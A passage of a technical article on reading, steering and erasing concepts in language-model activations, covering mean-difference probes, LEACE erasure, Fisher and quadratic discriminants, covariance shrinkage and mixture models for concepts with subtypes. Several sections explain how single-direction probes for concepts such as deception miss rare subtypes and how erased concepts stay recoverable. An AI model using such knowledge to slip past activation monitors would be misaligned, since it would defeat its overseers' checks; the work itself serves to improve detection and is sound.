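The first premise fails for a reader that detects "any of several subtypes", because no linear score does this in general. With the opposed subtypes above, the score |x₁| detects both, but a small step along δ raises it at x₁ = 1 and lowers it at x₁ = −1, so no single direction works from every starting point. The proof fails because a class's mean score no longer equals the score of its mean. Steering along δ can still work for a nonlinear reader. If the subtypes are at (6, 0) and (0, 6) and the reader's score is the larger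 coordinate, adding δ always raises the score, but nine times as fast where the first coordinate is larger. The layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so the first premise is at best an approximation for a real model.

### What erasing δ removes

Erasure depends on δ in a similar way. An affine eraser, which replaces x with Px + b, makes the class means equal if and only if Pδ = 0. *LEACE* gives the general version of this result, in which P must map every column of the cross-covariance between activations and labels to zero. A follow-up post by EleutherAI shows that for a binary label, the cross-covariance is p(1 − p)δ. The eraser therefore has to remove only δ.

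Many choices of P do this. The LEACE method uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Write μ for the mean of all activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, and assume that Σ has an inverse. For a yes-or-no label, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

Every activation moves parallel to δ, by a distance that depends on the covariance. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the simple projection is the special case in which the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

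In the earlier case of four orthogonal subtypes with equal shares, each d_k has length 6 and a component of 3 along δ. Erasing δ removes that component and leaves a length of √(36 − 9) ≈ 5.2. LEACE and simple projection give the same result here, by symmetry. After erasure, a linear probe trained to separate one subtype from the negatives still detects 99.8% of that subtype at a 1% false-alarm rate. With more subtypes, erasing δ shortens each d_k less, since the remaining length is 6√(1 − 1/K), which is 5.8 for sixteen subtypes.

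None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the pooled label. After erasure, the four subtype directions add up to zero, so a probe that scores one subtype 5.2 above the negatives scores each of the others 1.7 below them, and on average the positives score no higher than the negatives. The ranking can still carry information, since reversing that probe puts three of the four subtypes above the negatives and gives an overall AUC of about 0.67. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal, because the guarantee is about convex losses and AUC measures ranking.

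An eraser that uses the true label of every example doesn't remove the subtypes either. The follow-up post derives one that subtracts δ/2 from each positive and adds δ/2 to each negative when the classes are balanced. All members of a class shift by the same amount, so in the example every subtype again ends up 5.2 from the negatives. The post also warns that the method can make a concept easier for a nonlinear network to extract, because the shift depends on the label.

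### Why K subtypes can need K directions

Running the eraser a second time with the same labels does nothing, because δ is now zero. Removing the subtypes requires labels for them. A linear classifier can beat a constant guess at telling the negatives and the K subtypes apart unless all K + 1 groups have the same mean, so P must send every d_k to zero. This removes K dimensions if the d_k are linearly independent, and fewer if some are linear combinations of others. The LEACE paper erased part of speech from BERT, a small language model, using labels with 18 categories, and the eraser removed 17 dimensions.

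He and colleagues tested a two-direction case on chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the information needed to diagnose pneumothorax. A tube can shift the image's embedding (the vector a vision model computes for it) in one direction for patients with pneumothorax and in another for those without it. LEACE removes at most one direction, so unless the two shifts are parallel, at least one group keeps a linear trace of the tube. To rule out sampling error, they fitted the eraser on the same embeddings in which they then tried to detect tubes. A logistic regression given the diagnosis still detected tubes with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups. Erasing one direction per group lowered the AUCs to 0.502 and 0.483.

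That linear trace is small, and the damage done by the pooled direction is more striking. In the main experiment, erasing the pooled direction with LEACE cut the AUC of a linear pneumothorax probe from 0.907 to 0.731, while the two-direction eraser cut it only to 0.865. About 88% of patients with a tube had pneumothorax, against 11% of those without one, so the pooled δ for tubes contained a large composition term pointing toward the diagnosis, and erasing it removed much of what the authorised task needed. A practical weakness of the two-direction eraser is that it had to estimate the 768-dimensional direction for patients without pneumothorax from only about 100 positives.

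Subtypes missing from the data also remain after erasure. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE on twelve languages, and a classifier could still identify six others, including German and Swahili, with almost 100% accuracy. Similarly, when Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth, probes for the other types still worked.

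### What nonlinear readers can recover

Even removing every subtype direction protects only against linear classifiers. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, in which a linear classifier can't predict a yes-or-no label. A softmax classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the label. They prove that the label can be recovered this way whenever each region belongs to one class. The construction is relevant to language models because they end in a softmax over thousands of tokens, but the proof doesn't show that any trained model recovers a label this way.

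In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much information about a concept remains in practice after linear erasure. They used LEACE to erase sycophancy, gender and safety from the activations of 13 language models, then trained small neural networks to recover them. The networks were on average about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger class, and they fell to within half a point of that baseline in only 5 of 39 cases. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy but not for the other two concepts. When they also removed the largest differences between the two classes' covariance matrices, the networks' average advantage over the baseline fell to about 9 points. Separated subtypes would produce such differences, because they stretch a class along the lines between them, but the classes' spreads could also differ for other reasons.

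A network can also restore linear information after an erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE to a measure of spatial extent, and within one attention sub-layer a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before. The eraser's guarantee covered only the average of the tokens, so the next layer may have rebuilt the measure from individual tokens.

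As a remedy, the LEACE paper erases at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that have already passed through the earlier erasers. Erasing part of speech this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which the paper attributes to collateral damage.

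## Correcting for spread: Fisher's discriminant and unequal covariances

The mean difference δ uses only the centres of the two classes, but a probe's success also depends on how widely the scores spread around those centres. If activations vary a lot along δ for reasons unrelated to the concept, another direction can separate the classes better. Ronald Fisher solved this problem in 1936 to distinguish iris species by their flower measurements. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) describes the solution as the linear function that best discriminates between the chosen classes.

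### Fisher's ratio

Let p be the share of positives in the data, and let Σ1 and Σ0 be the covariance matrices of the two classes. The within-class covariance is their weighted average:

S = pΣ1 + (1 − p)Σ0.

A probe along w scores the positives higher than the negatives by w·δ on average, and wᵀSw is the average variance of its scores within a class. Fisher's criterion is the ratio

J(w) = (w·δ)² / wᵀSw,

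which is the between-class variance of the scores divided by the within-class variance, up to a constant.

To maximise it, change to coordinates in which S is the identity by writing u = S^½w. The ratio becomes (u·S^−½δ)²/|u|², and it is largest when u is parallel to S^−½δ. Changing back gives the Fisher direction:

w = S⁻¹δ.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) projects the data onto this direction and applies a threshold. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUC. If the spread is the same in every direction, w is parallel to δ. Otherwise, the correction divides the component of δ along each principal axis of S by the variance along that axis.

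*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The class means differ by δ = (3, 0), so the second channel has the same mean in both classes. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher direction is (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the channel that contains no signal. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the second cancels much of the noise in the first. The AUC rises from 0.982 along δ to 0.9995 along the Fisher direction.

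### What the correction does to subtypes

Suppose the positive class has subtypes that all have the same noise covariance N. The covariance of the class is then N plus the scatter of the subtype means around the class mean:

Σ1 = N + Σ π_k (d_k − δ)(d_k − δ)ᵀ.

This scatter among the subtypes goes into S along with the noise, so Fisher's correction reduces the weight on whatever distinguishes the subtypes but not on what they share.

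In the running example, the subtype directions are (6, 0) and (0, 6), with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Written in terms of the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are

- common subtype: 3(1, 1) + 3(1, −1)
- rare subtype: 3(1, 1) − 3(1, −1)
- mean difference: 3(1, 1) + 2.4(1, −1).

Both subtypes have the same component along (1, 1) and opposite components along (1, −1). With equally many positives and negatives, S has variance 1 along (1, 1) and 4.24 along (1, −1). Dividing the components of the mean difference by these variances gives w = 3(1, 1) + 0.57(1, −1), or about (3.57, 2.43). This is still a single direction, and computing it requires no subtype labels. The rare subtype's AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.99, and the common subtype's stays above 0.999. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe now catches 85% of the rare subtype instead of 5%.

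The gain depends on how much of S the scatter makes up. If the rare subtype's share is 1% instead of 10%, the correction raises its AUC only from 0.52 to 0.75. If the share stays at 10% but there is only one positive for every nine negatives, S is mostly the covariance of the negatives, and the subtype's AUC reaches 0.92 instead of 0.99.

The angle between the subtypes matters most. Only this angle varies in the table; the lengths are fixed at 6, the shares are fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, and the classes are balanced. The common subtype's AUC is above 0.99 in every row.

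| Angle between subtype directions | Rare subtype's AUC along δ | Rare subtype's AUC along w |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 150° | below 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 180° | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At 120°, the correction turns a probe that ranks the rare subtype almost entirely backwards into a fairly good one. At 150°, the correction isn't enough, although the direction halfway between the subtypes still works well for both, with an AUC of 0.86 for each. Fisher's ratio weights subtypes by their shares, so maximizing it need not give a direction that works equally well for both. At 180°, the scatter lies along δ, so the correction changes the length of w but not its direction. If the opposed subtypes have equal shares, δ and w are both zero.

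The correction also leaves the direction unchanged when the subtypes are equal and orthogonal. If K subtypes have length 6 and equal shares, (d_k − δ)·δ = 36/K − 36/K = 0, so the scatter is perpendicular to δ and w is parallel to δ. With sixteen such subtypes, the probe's AUC is still 0.856. A better estimator of a single direction wouldn't raise it, because δ already has the highest overall AUC of any linear score in this arrangement.

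### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues wrote their paper because neuroscientists were reading classifier weights as maps of the brain. In their example, a surgeon who used the weights (1, 2) to locate a brain function would cut in the wrong place. They distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. The earlier example, with a concept in one coordinate and noise shared by both, is the same as one of theirs in which the noise is a heartbeat. Its filter is (1, −1) and its pattern is (1, 0).

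For a linear probe, the pattern is the total covariance of the data times w. The total covariance C consists of the spread within the classes and the spread between their means, C = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. Therefore

Cw = δ + p(1 − p)(δᵀS⁻¹δ)δ,

which is a multiple of δ. In the brain example, C has variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, and C(1, 2) = (2.67, 0). The pattern correctly shows no signal in the second channel.

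This is the usual argument for reading with w and steering with δ. The identity holds for classes of any shape, including those with subtypes. In the running example, the pattern of the corrected probe is again (5.4, 0.6). So if someone uses the Fisher direction to detect the rare subtype and then converts it to a pattern for steering, they get a vector with only a small component for that subtype.

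S combines noise unrelated to the concept with differences between subtypes, which are part of the concept. Discounting both kinds of variation improves a probe. There is no reason to correct a steering vector for the noise, but discounting the differences between subtypes may improve it. In the running example, where the noise is round, moving the negative mean along w brings it within 4.96 units of the rare subtype's mean, compared with 5.96 along δ. Real activations contain both kinds of variation, so the best steering direction could lie somewhere between w and δ.

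Sadeghi and Becker searched that range with the family (S + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies the full correction, and a very large one gives δ. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27 to 56% more strongly than δ on held-out reviews. But when the fitting texts matched the steering texts, the gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, the largest gain over δ was 9.6%. These experiments give little reason to think that partial correction helps steering by balancing subtypes, though they weren't designed to test that.

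Braun measured how well the positive and negative activations of steering datasets separated along different directions. Separation along δ correlated strongly with separation along a logistic-regression direction but not significantly with separation along the LDA direction. The classes didn't overlap along the LDA direction even for behaviours that were hard to steer, so clean separation by a corrected probe is weak evidence that adding δ will work. It may not show that the concept is easy to read either, since a correction with thousands of free dimensions can separate a small sample by fitting its noise.

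### Corrected and uncorrected probes in practice

Marks and Tegmark introduced both versions to the study of truth in language models as "mass-mean probing". They used the corrected direction, S⁻¹δ, only on held-out statements from the dataset the probe was trained on, and δ on every other dataset, because they had found that the correction improved accuracy on the training distribution but generalised worse. These probes were about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B LLaMA-2 models, but less accurate in the 7B model. They also proved that logistic regression arrives at the Fisher direction given unlimited data if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

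The intervention results seem reliable. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, reproduced one of the steering tests with scores of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. Probe accuracies matched less well, differing from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points.

A correction can hurt on new data because the Fisher direction relies on how noise is correlated in the training set, and another dataset may have different correlations. If the covariance in the two-channel example changes from −0.30 to +0.30, adding the second channel increases the noise, and the AUC along (1, 2) falls from 0.9995 to 0.90. The AUC along δ remains 0.982.

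Empirical results on this vary. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the word was right. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. Each cell of the table gives the AUC along δ, then along the Fisher direction.

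| Model | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.657 / 0.767 | 0.616 / 0.703 | not significant / 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.552 / 0.656 | 0.597 / 0.630 | 0.589 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.541 / 0.696 | 0.671 / 0.643 | 0.672 / 0.595 |

The correction helped in all three models on TriviaQA. On the new datasets it helped in two models and hurt in Qwen. The Qwen result on PopQA is hard to interpret, because the models often asked for clarification and the automatic grading counted that as a wrong answer. The correction doesn't always generalise worse than δ, although Marks and Tegmark's experience might suggest that it does. But δ can outperform it by a wide margin on new data, even when δ does poorly on the training distribution.

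In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared probes on factual and hallucinated answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The average AUC was 0.834 along δ, 0.920 for LDA with a stabilised covariance estimate, and 0.952 for regularised logistic regression. Correcting for spread accounts for about 73% of the gap between δ and the best linear probe.

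Lee and colleagues also found that detection fell to 0.499 after they removed δ, and concluded that a shift in the mean dominates the signal. For linear probes, however, this test provides little evidence about the shape of the classes, because removing δ meets the criterion for linear erasure whatever their shape.

In an appendix, Ying and colleagues compared the same three types of probe on Llama-3.3-70B at five layers, training on the last token, on every token separately or on the average over tokens. They judged the probes by how well training on one kind of truth let them rank statements of other kinds. They chose logistic regression with averaged tokens and very little regularisation. Most kinds of truth had about 1,200 statements, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so LDA may have performed worse because its covariance was hard to estimate.

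The covariance is also useful for predicting whether a probe will work on new data. If w_F is the Fisher direction of the new dataset, then δ = Sw_F, and the separation that any other probe w achieves is

w·δ / √(wᵀSw) = cos_S(w, w_F) · √(δᵀS⁻¹δ),

where cos_S is a cosine similarity that uses wᵀSw_F in place of the ordinary inner product. The square root is the best separation possible on the new data, so cos_S is the fraction of it that w achieves. Ying and colleagues found that a version of this measure predicted transfer between datasets almost perfectly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) extends the result to gender and general text classification, with similar results for three ways of estimating the covariance. Ordinary cosine similarity can be near zero for two probes that rank examples almost identically, because it counts differences along directions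 in which activations barely vary.

### Classes with different covariances

Fisher's ratio averages the two class covariances, which is natural when they are equal. A class with subtypes usually has a larger covariance than one without, so the classes for a concept like deception are probably heteroscedastic, meaning their covariances differ.

For Gaussian classes, the earlier formula for a subtype's AUC along δ extends to a whole class and any direction w:

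AUC = Φ( w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ0 + Σ1)w) ).

This has the same form as Fisher's ratio with Σ0 + Σ1 in place of S, so the direction that maximises it is

w = (Σ0 + Σ1)⁻¹δ.

John Su and Jun Liu published this result in 1993, in work on combining medical markers into one diagnostic score. When the classes are the same size, S is the average of Σ0 and Σ1, which gives the ordinary Fisher direction.

For example, let δ = (2, 2), let the negatives have variance 1 in every direction, and let the positives have variance 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The sum Σ0 + Σ1 then has 17 and 2 on its diagonal. The AUC along δ is Φ(8/√76) = 0.82. The best direction is (2/17, 1), which puts little weight on the first coordinate, and its AUC is 0.93.

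The standard Fisher direction does worse than this when the class sizes are unequal. Its AUC is 0.90 if positives make up 10% of the data and 0.83 if they make up 1%, which is hardly better than δ. Monitoring data often has very few positives. Weighting the two covariances equally, whatever the class sizes, avoids this drop.

The direction with the highest AUC isn't always best for a detector with a fixed false-alarm rate. In the same example, at a 1% false-alarm rate, δ detects 57% of the positives and the AUC-optimal direction only 46%. Positives with very high first coordinates are easy to detect, but the AUC-optimal direction misses them in exchange for ranking the rest more reliably.

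T. W. Anderson and R. R. Bahadur had described the full range of choices in 1962. A linear rule makes two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. They showed that the rules worth considering, those for which no other linear rule reduces one error rate without raising the other, have the form

w = (t0Σ0 + t1Σ1)⁻¹δ,

where the weights t0 and t1 depend on how the user trades off the two errors. At 1% false alarms in the example, nearly all of the weight goes to Σ0, and the best direction is about (0.68, 1). It still catches only slightly more than 57%, so δ happens to be almost optimal at that threshold.

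### When the means coincide

All of these directions are some matrix times δ, so they vanish when the class means are equal. The classes can still differ in their covariances, and then a quadratic rule can separate them. For two Gaussian classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is, up to a constant,

q(x) = ½(x − μ0)ᵀΣ0⁻¹(x − μ0) − ½(x − μ1)ᵀΣ1⁻¹(x − μ1).

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) uses this as its score. When the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving the Fisher direction.

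With two equal subtypes at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) and the negatives at the origin, the positive class has mean zero and variance 37 along the first coordinate. The score q is proportional to x₁², which gives the two-sided rule that opposed subtypes require, with an AUC above 0.9999. QDA would use the same rule if the positives formed a single Gaussian with variance 37, but the AUC would be only 0.90 because many positives would lie near the origin.

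Bhandari and colleagues deliberately chose labels that create a similar problem. Their positive class consists of correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False", and the negative class contains the other two combinations. If a model represented correctness on one axis and the appended word on another, the positives would lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means would be zero, and no linear probe could beat chance, but the quadratic score x₁x₂ would separate the classes perfectly. Their linear probes succeeded, which suggests that the models compute whether the word fits the answer. A small neural network scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher in AUC than LDA on the TriviaQA test set, but Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the network may itself be combining correctness and the appended word.

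QDA has to estimate two covariance matrices, each from only one class, and the added estimation error can outweigh the benefit of modelling them separately. Houdouin, Pascal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Classification with Flexible Discriminant Analysis in Heterogeneous Data*, tested several quadratic methods on spam detection and on locating proteins in cells. Plain LDA beat all of them, including the best, a variant that can largely ignore differences between the covariances. In their simulations with ten dimensions and 5,000 training points, QDA was only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points below the best method, although the clusters weren't Gaussian. Those conditions are much easier than working with activations that have thousands of dimensions.

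Another approach keeps linear directions but allows more than one. Fisher's criterion gives only one direction for two classes, since the only between-class information it uses is δ. Marco Loog and Robert Duin proposed an extension in 2004 based on the Chernoff distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that takes both means and covariances into account. For classes of equal size, in coordinates where S is the identity, it uses the matrix

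M = δδᵀ − 2(log Σ0 + log Σ1),

where the logarithm of a covariance matrix replaces the variance along each of its axes with the logarithm of that variance. The directions to keep are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. If the covariances are equal, the logarithms are zero and only Fisher's direction remains.

For the two opposed subtypes, M has an eigenvalue of 4.6 along the first coordinate and zero elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector gives the right direction even though δ is zero. For two equal orthogonal subtypes at (6, 0) and (0, 6), the eigenvalues are 18 along (1, 1), the direction the subtypes share, and 3.3 along (1, −1), the direction in which they differ, so the criterion captures both.

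With four such subtypes, the criterion keeps four dimensions. A detector that flags any activation scoring high enough along at least one d_k then catches 99.9% of the positives at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 75% for a detector that uses δ. But Loog and Duin's criterion finds only the space that contains the subtypes, so finding each d_k within it requires a model of the clusters.

### Estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions

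A mean difference in d dimensions has d numbers to estimate, but a covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2, or about 8 million for d = 4,000. With fewer examples than dimensions, S isn't invertible. Joad and colleagues used 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts, which give a matrix of rank at most 62 in a space of thousands of dimensions. The training data then have no within-class variance along most directions, and an unregularised correction would use only those directions. Every training example in a class would get the same score along the resulting direction, so the training set would look perfectly separated whether or not the concept is present.

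Having more examples than dimensions isn't enough to make the sample covariance S accurate. Bhandari and colleagues give an example where the true covariance is the identity, so every variance is 1. With 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated variances along the axes of S range from 0.37 to 1.94. Inverting S gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most.

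Suppose two round Gaussian classes of equal size are 3 standard deviations apart in d = 4,000 dimensions. The true Fisher direction is then δ, the difference between the class means, so no correction is needed. Estimating the correction anyway weakens the probe, multiplying its separation of the classes by about √(1 − d/n), where n is the total number of examples.

| Number of examples | AUC, mean difference | AUC, Fisher direction |
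|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 40,000 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| 8,000 | 0.972 | 0.913 |
| 5,000 | 0.966 | 0.792 |

In 2004, Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved that when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples, Fisher's rule with a generalised inverse can become no better than random guessing in the worst case. A rule that ignores correlations and divides each coordinate of δ by its variance can still do well if the true covariance isn't too elongated.

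But ignoring correlations hurts performance when there is enough data to estimate them. With 643,000 to 1.2 million training examples per model, Bhandari and colleagues got validation AUCs of 0.61 to 0.77 from full LDA probes and 0.52 to 0.65 from versions without correlations. Going from 20,000 examples to the full set raised the test AUC by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen.

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity, which raises the underestimated variances and lowers the overestimated ones. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the amount of mixing from the data and uses more when sampling noise is large. On Bhandari and colleagues' full dataset, it gave the simpler matrix a weight below 0.0001 and changed almost nothing. Lee and colleagues had only 4,000 to 20,000 examples in about 4,000 dimensions, so their LDA probes depended much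 more on shrinkage. When they instead rescaled the activations to have equal variance in all directions before fitting a logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, as one would expect if the rescaling amplified noise.

Adding λI to S in Sadeghi and Becker's family (S + λI)⁻¹δ is also a form of shrinkage. They tried 13 values of λ over six orders of magnitude. For all three models and both concepts, probes worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, and steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which leaves the direction nearly uncorrected. The best λ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

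Shrinkage has a drawback when a class has subtypes, because it moves the probe back toward δ. Suppose the two coordinates of the running example are among thousands of others with variance 1, so that the average variance is about 1. With a perfectly known covariance, the rare subtype's AUC is 0.99 at λ = 0, 0.98 at λ = 1 and 0.84 at λ = 10, and it approaches δ's AUC of 0.68 as λ grows. Light shrinkage therefore keeps nearly all of the benefit of correcting for spread, but a small dataset that needs heavy shrinkage loses much of it.

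## Modelling a class as a mixture of subtypes

Mixture discriminant analysis (MDA), which Hastie and Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Discriminant Analysis by Gaussian Mixtures*, gives each class several centres instead of one. It extends LDA by modelling each class as a mixture of Gaussians, and it is meant especially for classes that form clusters. All clusters in both classes share one covariance matrix, W. If the positive class has K subtypes, its density is

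f₁(x) = Σ π_k φ(x; m_k, W),

where φ(x; m, W) is the density of a Gaussian with mean m and covariance W. The matrix W describes the spread within subtypes. Fisher's S also contains the scatter between the subtype means, but W doesn't.

### Fitting the mixture

The labels give each example's class but not its subtype. If the subtypes were known, the shares, means and covariance would be simple averages. Given those values, it would be easy to calculate which subtype each example probably belongs to. Once the user has chosen the number of subtypes, K, the expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

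1. The expectation step computes the probability that example x_i came from subtype k, given the current estimates: r_ik = π_k φ(x_i; m_k, W) / Σ_j π_j φ(x_i; m_j, W). In their teaching slides, Hastie and Tibshirani (2008) call this probability a responsibility.
2. The maximisation step treats the responsibilities as fractional memberships. The new π_k is the average of r_ik over the positive examples, and the new m_k is the average of the x_i weighted by r_ik. The new W is the average of (x_i − m_k)(x_i − m_k)ᵀ, weighted in the same way, over the examples of both classes.

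Suppose four positive activations have the values 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a single coordinate. The fit ignores the negatives and starts with means of 2 and 4, equal shares and a variance of 4. The example at 0 then belongs to the upper cluster with probability 0.18, and the example at 6 with probability 0.82. Averaging with these weights moves the means to 1.6 and 4.4. The next three rounds give 1.3 and 4.7, 1.0 and 5.0, and 0.6 and 5.4. The fifth round reaches 0.5 and 5.5, the centres of the two obvious groups.

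A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the data, but the result can depend on the starting guess. If both means start at 3 in this example, every responsibility is ½ and the means never separate. In their work on long-tailed classes, Bolatov and colleagues note that finding the best-fitting mixture is NP-hard even when all clusters share a diagonal covariance, and that EM is not guaranteed to find it. Users therefore usually run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

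### From clusters to a detector

Suppose the negatives form one cluster with mean μ0 and covariance W. Dividing the density of subtype k by that of the negatives cancels the quadratic terms and leaves exp(w_k·x − c_k), where

w_k = W⁻¹d_k and c_k = ½ w_k·(m_k + μ0).

If p is the share of positives in the data, the log-odds that x is positive are therefore

log(p/(1 − p)) + log Σ π_k exp(w_k·x − c_k).

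Each w_k is the Fisher direction for separating subtype k from the negatives, and w_k·x − c_k is zero halfway between their means. The logarithm of a sum of K exponentials is at least the largest exponent and at most log K above it, so the log-odds are high if any one subtype has a high score, and low scores for the other subtypes barely change them. The rule is a soft OR over K linear probes.

When K = 1, the sum has one term, W equals Fisher's S, and d_1 equals δ. The log-odds are then a constant plus (S⁻¹δ)·x, which is Fisher's rule.

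A pooled probe averages the subtype directions w_k into one direction, W⁻¹δ = Σ π_k w_k, and scores x along it, while MDA scores x for each subtype and then combines the scores. If all subtypes are the same Mahalanobis distance from the negatives' mean μ0, the gradient of MDA's log-odds at μ0 is exactly W⁻¹δ, so the two methods agree near that point. As x moves toward one subtype, the gradient turns toward that subtype's w_k, and the pooled probe's fixed direction fits less well.

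### What the mixture gains

The earlier numerical cases show how much this helps. The figures below are upper limits on what a fitted mixture could achieve, because they are calculated with the clusters known exactly.

If two opposed subtypes at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) have equal shares and the classes are the same size, the log-odds are log cosh(6x₁) − 18. They depend only on |x₁|, so the mixture gives the same two-sided rule as QDA. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the mixture rule still catches 99.9% of the rare subtype at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a probe along δ catches almost none.

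The mixture rule's advantage over δ grows with the number of subtypes when they are equal and orthogonal. The table compares δ with a simplified mixture rule that takes the largest of the K scores. The full rule does at least as well as the simplified one, because thresholding the true log-odds detects the most positives possible at any false-alarm rate.

| Number of subtypes | Caught by δ at 1% false alarms | Caught by the largest of K scores |
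|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 20% | 99.7% |
| 36 | 9% | 99.5% |

Each extra subtype adds a score that could produce a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise, but it rises slowly, from 2.8 standard deviations for four subtypes to 3.5 for thirty-six.

In the running example, with subtypes at (6, 0) and (0, 6) and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the Fisher direction leaves little room for improvement. Its overall AUC is 0.999, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches 98% of the positives, while the mixture rule catches almost all of them. Most of that small gain comes from the rare subtype, where detection rises from 85% to 99.9%, so the mixture rule could matter to someone who cares about that subtype.

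The mixture has a much larger advantage when the rare subtype's share falls to 1%. The Fisher direction then catches about 9% of the subtype, while the mixture rule catches 99.8%. The small share does the mixture rule little harm because it enters the log-odds only as log π_k. At 1%, this lowers the rare subtype's score by 4.6, which is offset if the activation lies 0.77 standard deviations further along d_k. Estimation is the harder problem, since 1,000 positives would include only about ten examples of the subtype.

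### Subtypes and directions

The log-odds depend on x only through the scores w_k·x, so the detector needs as many directions as there are linearly independent d_k. This number can be far smaller than the number of subtypes. If the negatives are at the origin and the subtypes are at (4, 0), (7, 0) and (10, 0), one direction and one threshold are enough, so a mixture is unnecessary.

Even when the subtypes' centres lie on one line, separating the classes may take more than one threshold. In the long-tail model of Bolatov and colleagues, one class is a single cluster that lies between the common and rare clusters of the other. LDA and MDA can both project onto the line through the three centres, but LDA places only one threshold on it, while MDA places two. With neighbouring centres 6 standard deviations apart and a rare share of 10%, their formula gives LDA an error rate of 5.4%, nearly all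 of it from the rare cluster. Two well-placed thresholds reduce this to about 0.2%. In their theorem, MDA's error approaches zero as the clusters move apart and the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the noise level and the shares are known, and it applies to centres estimated from the data's moments rather than by EM.

In *Graphical Tools for Model-based Mixture Discriminant Analysis*, Scrucca (2018) states that MDA can produce at most one fewer direction than the total number of clusters in all classes. Some of these directions may be irrelevant to the concept. Suppose honest and deceptive replies both come from two topics, the noise is equal in every direction, and deception adds the same shift to activations in both topics, at a right angle to the difference between the topics. The four clusters then span two dimensions instead of the maximum three, but only the direction of the shift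 separates the classes. Scrucca, whose purpose is to plot fitted mixtures, therefore adds a version that looks for the directions that best separate classes instead of clusters.

### Subclass discriminant analysis

Zhu and Martinez (2006), in *Subclass discriminant analysis*, keep Fisher's approach of finding a good projection but let each class have several centres. Their method (SDA) first clusters the examples within each class. It then builds a between-class matrix from the differences between subclass means, using only pairs that belong to different classes. *Palmprint and Face Multi-Modal Biometric Recognition Based on SDA-GSVD and Its Kernelization* gives the general formula. For one negative cluster, it reduces to p(1 − p) times

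Σ π_k d_k d_kᵀ = δδᵀ + Σ π_k (d_k − δ)(d_k − δ)ᵀ.

Fisher's criterion has only δδᵀ in the numerator and treats the scatter among the subtypes as noise by putting it in the denominator. SDA counts that scatter as part of the signal. When opposed subtypes have equal shares, δδᵀ is zero but the scatter still lies along the line between them, so SDA finds the right direction.

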